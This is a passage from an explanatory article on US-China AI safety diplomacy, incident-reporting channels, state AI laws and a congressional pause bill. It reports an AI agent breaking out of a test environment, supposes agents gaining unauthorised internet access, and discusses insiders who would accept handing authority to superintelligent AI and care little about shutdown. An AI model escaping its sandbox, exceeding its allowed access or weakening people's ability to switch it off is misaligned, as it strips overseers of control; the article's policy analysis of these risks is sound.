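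But Gao would make an exception for systems that can change their own goals or go beyond the limits their designers set, which he would restrict, according to 72news.ru. An agent that breaks out of a test environment arguably goes beyond those limits, so his exception could cover the kind of incident that led OpenAI to stop training. He and Amodei may disagree less about the danger than about whether to slow a whole field because some of its systems are unsafe.

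Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, compared AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation. The comparison also supports pauses, because regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes, and China's was among the first. Gong wanted the pace of AI to depend on evidence and markets rather than on influential people with interests of their own. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, he also urged mandatory incident reporting, which would give regulators more of the evidence he wants.

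Gao and Gong advise the government but don't decide its policy. Huawei's Eric Xu, who suggested that Chinese models may be too far behind to pose the risks Americans talk about, speaks for a company. Still, their remarks fit the ministry's reply. No prominent Chinese developer or official is known to have offered to delay a model in return for an American delay. Such an offer would have been a good way to test whether the appeal was only a tactic.

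### A hotline between rivals

The two governments did agree on one practical measure, a channel for telling each other about dangerous AI incidents, which they set up after Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely case would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the channel to cover accidents that cause serious harm, such as an unintended cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

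Before either government can warn the other, it has to learn about the accident. Triolo said both would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be to count. Suppose a Chinese AI agent disrupts a hospital in Ohio and the agent's developer notices within an hour. If the developer isn't required to tell Beijing, the channel won't help the hospital.

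A government that sends a warning through the channel would also reveal that one of its systems failed, and perhaps how to make it fail again. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The Korea Times describes a discouraging precedent from the 2023 spy balloon crisis, when Beijing declined the Pentagon's call on a crisis line.

Officials expected to hold the next round of talks around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November. Trump and Xi reportedly discussed "joint guardrails" that month, but Kanchwala found no sign of a follow-up meeting at the summit and describes the status of the dialogue in early December as unclear. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the two countries' relationship allows.

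### States and the new Congress

American states have gone further than Washington in making AI rules. New York's RAISE Act, a frontier-model law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, will add to California's rules on reporting incidents. These laws bind companies, but the states also risk losing jobs and tax revenue if a company that dislikes the rules moves elsewhere. California risks more than New York because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there.

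Some members of Congress would give up far more. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist. After the November elections, Sanders called on the incoming Democratic majority to pause advanced development. If Congress passed the bill, the United States would slow its most valuable technology for the sake of safety far more than any company has. So far, the bill's sponsors have faced only the industry's anger.

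### Do the people inside want to keep control?

The actions of companies and governments in 2026 are an imperfect guide to what the people in them believe. A White House official may be very frightened of losing control of AI but unable to change the president's mind. An engineer at Anthropic may work on a delayed model without thinking the delay is necessary.

Some people in the industry may not regard losing control as a disaster. Lotz cites Axios reporting that some Anthropic employees now expect humanity to safely hand authority to superintelligent systems rather than fight to keep it. Others strongly dispute this, and Amodei has rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. But an employee who welcomed such a handover could work hard on alignment and still care little about whether people can switch the system off.

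Researchers could separate these beliefs by asking officials and AI staff the same survey questions. They would have to ask how likely respondents think loss of control is and what chance of it they would accept for a year's lead over a rival. Because of the possible handover, they would also have to ask whether respondents want people to keep the power to shut AI down once they trust it.
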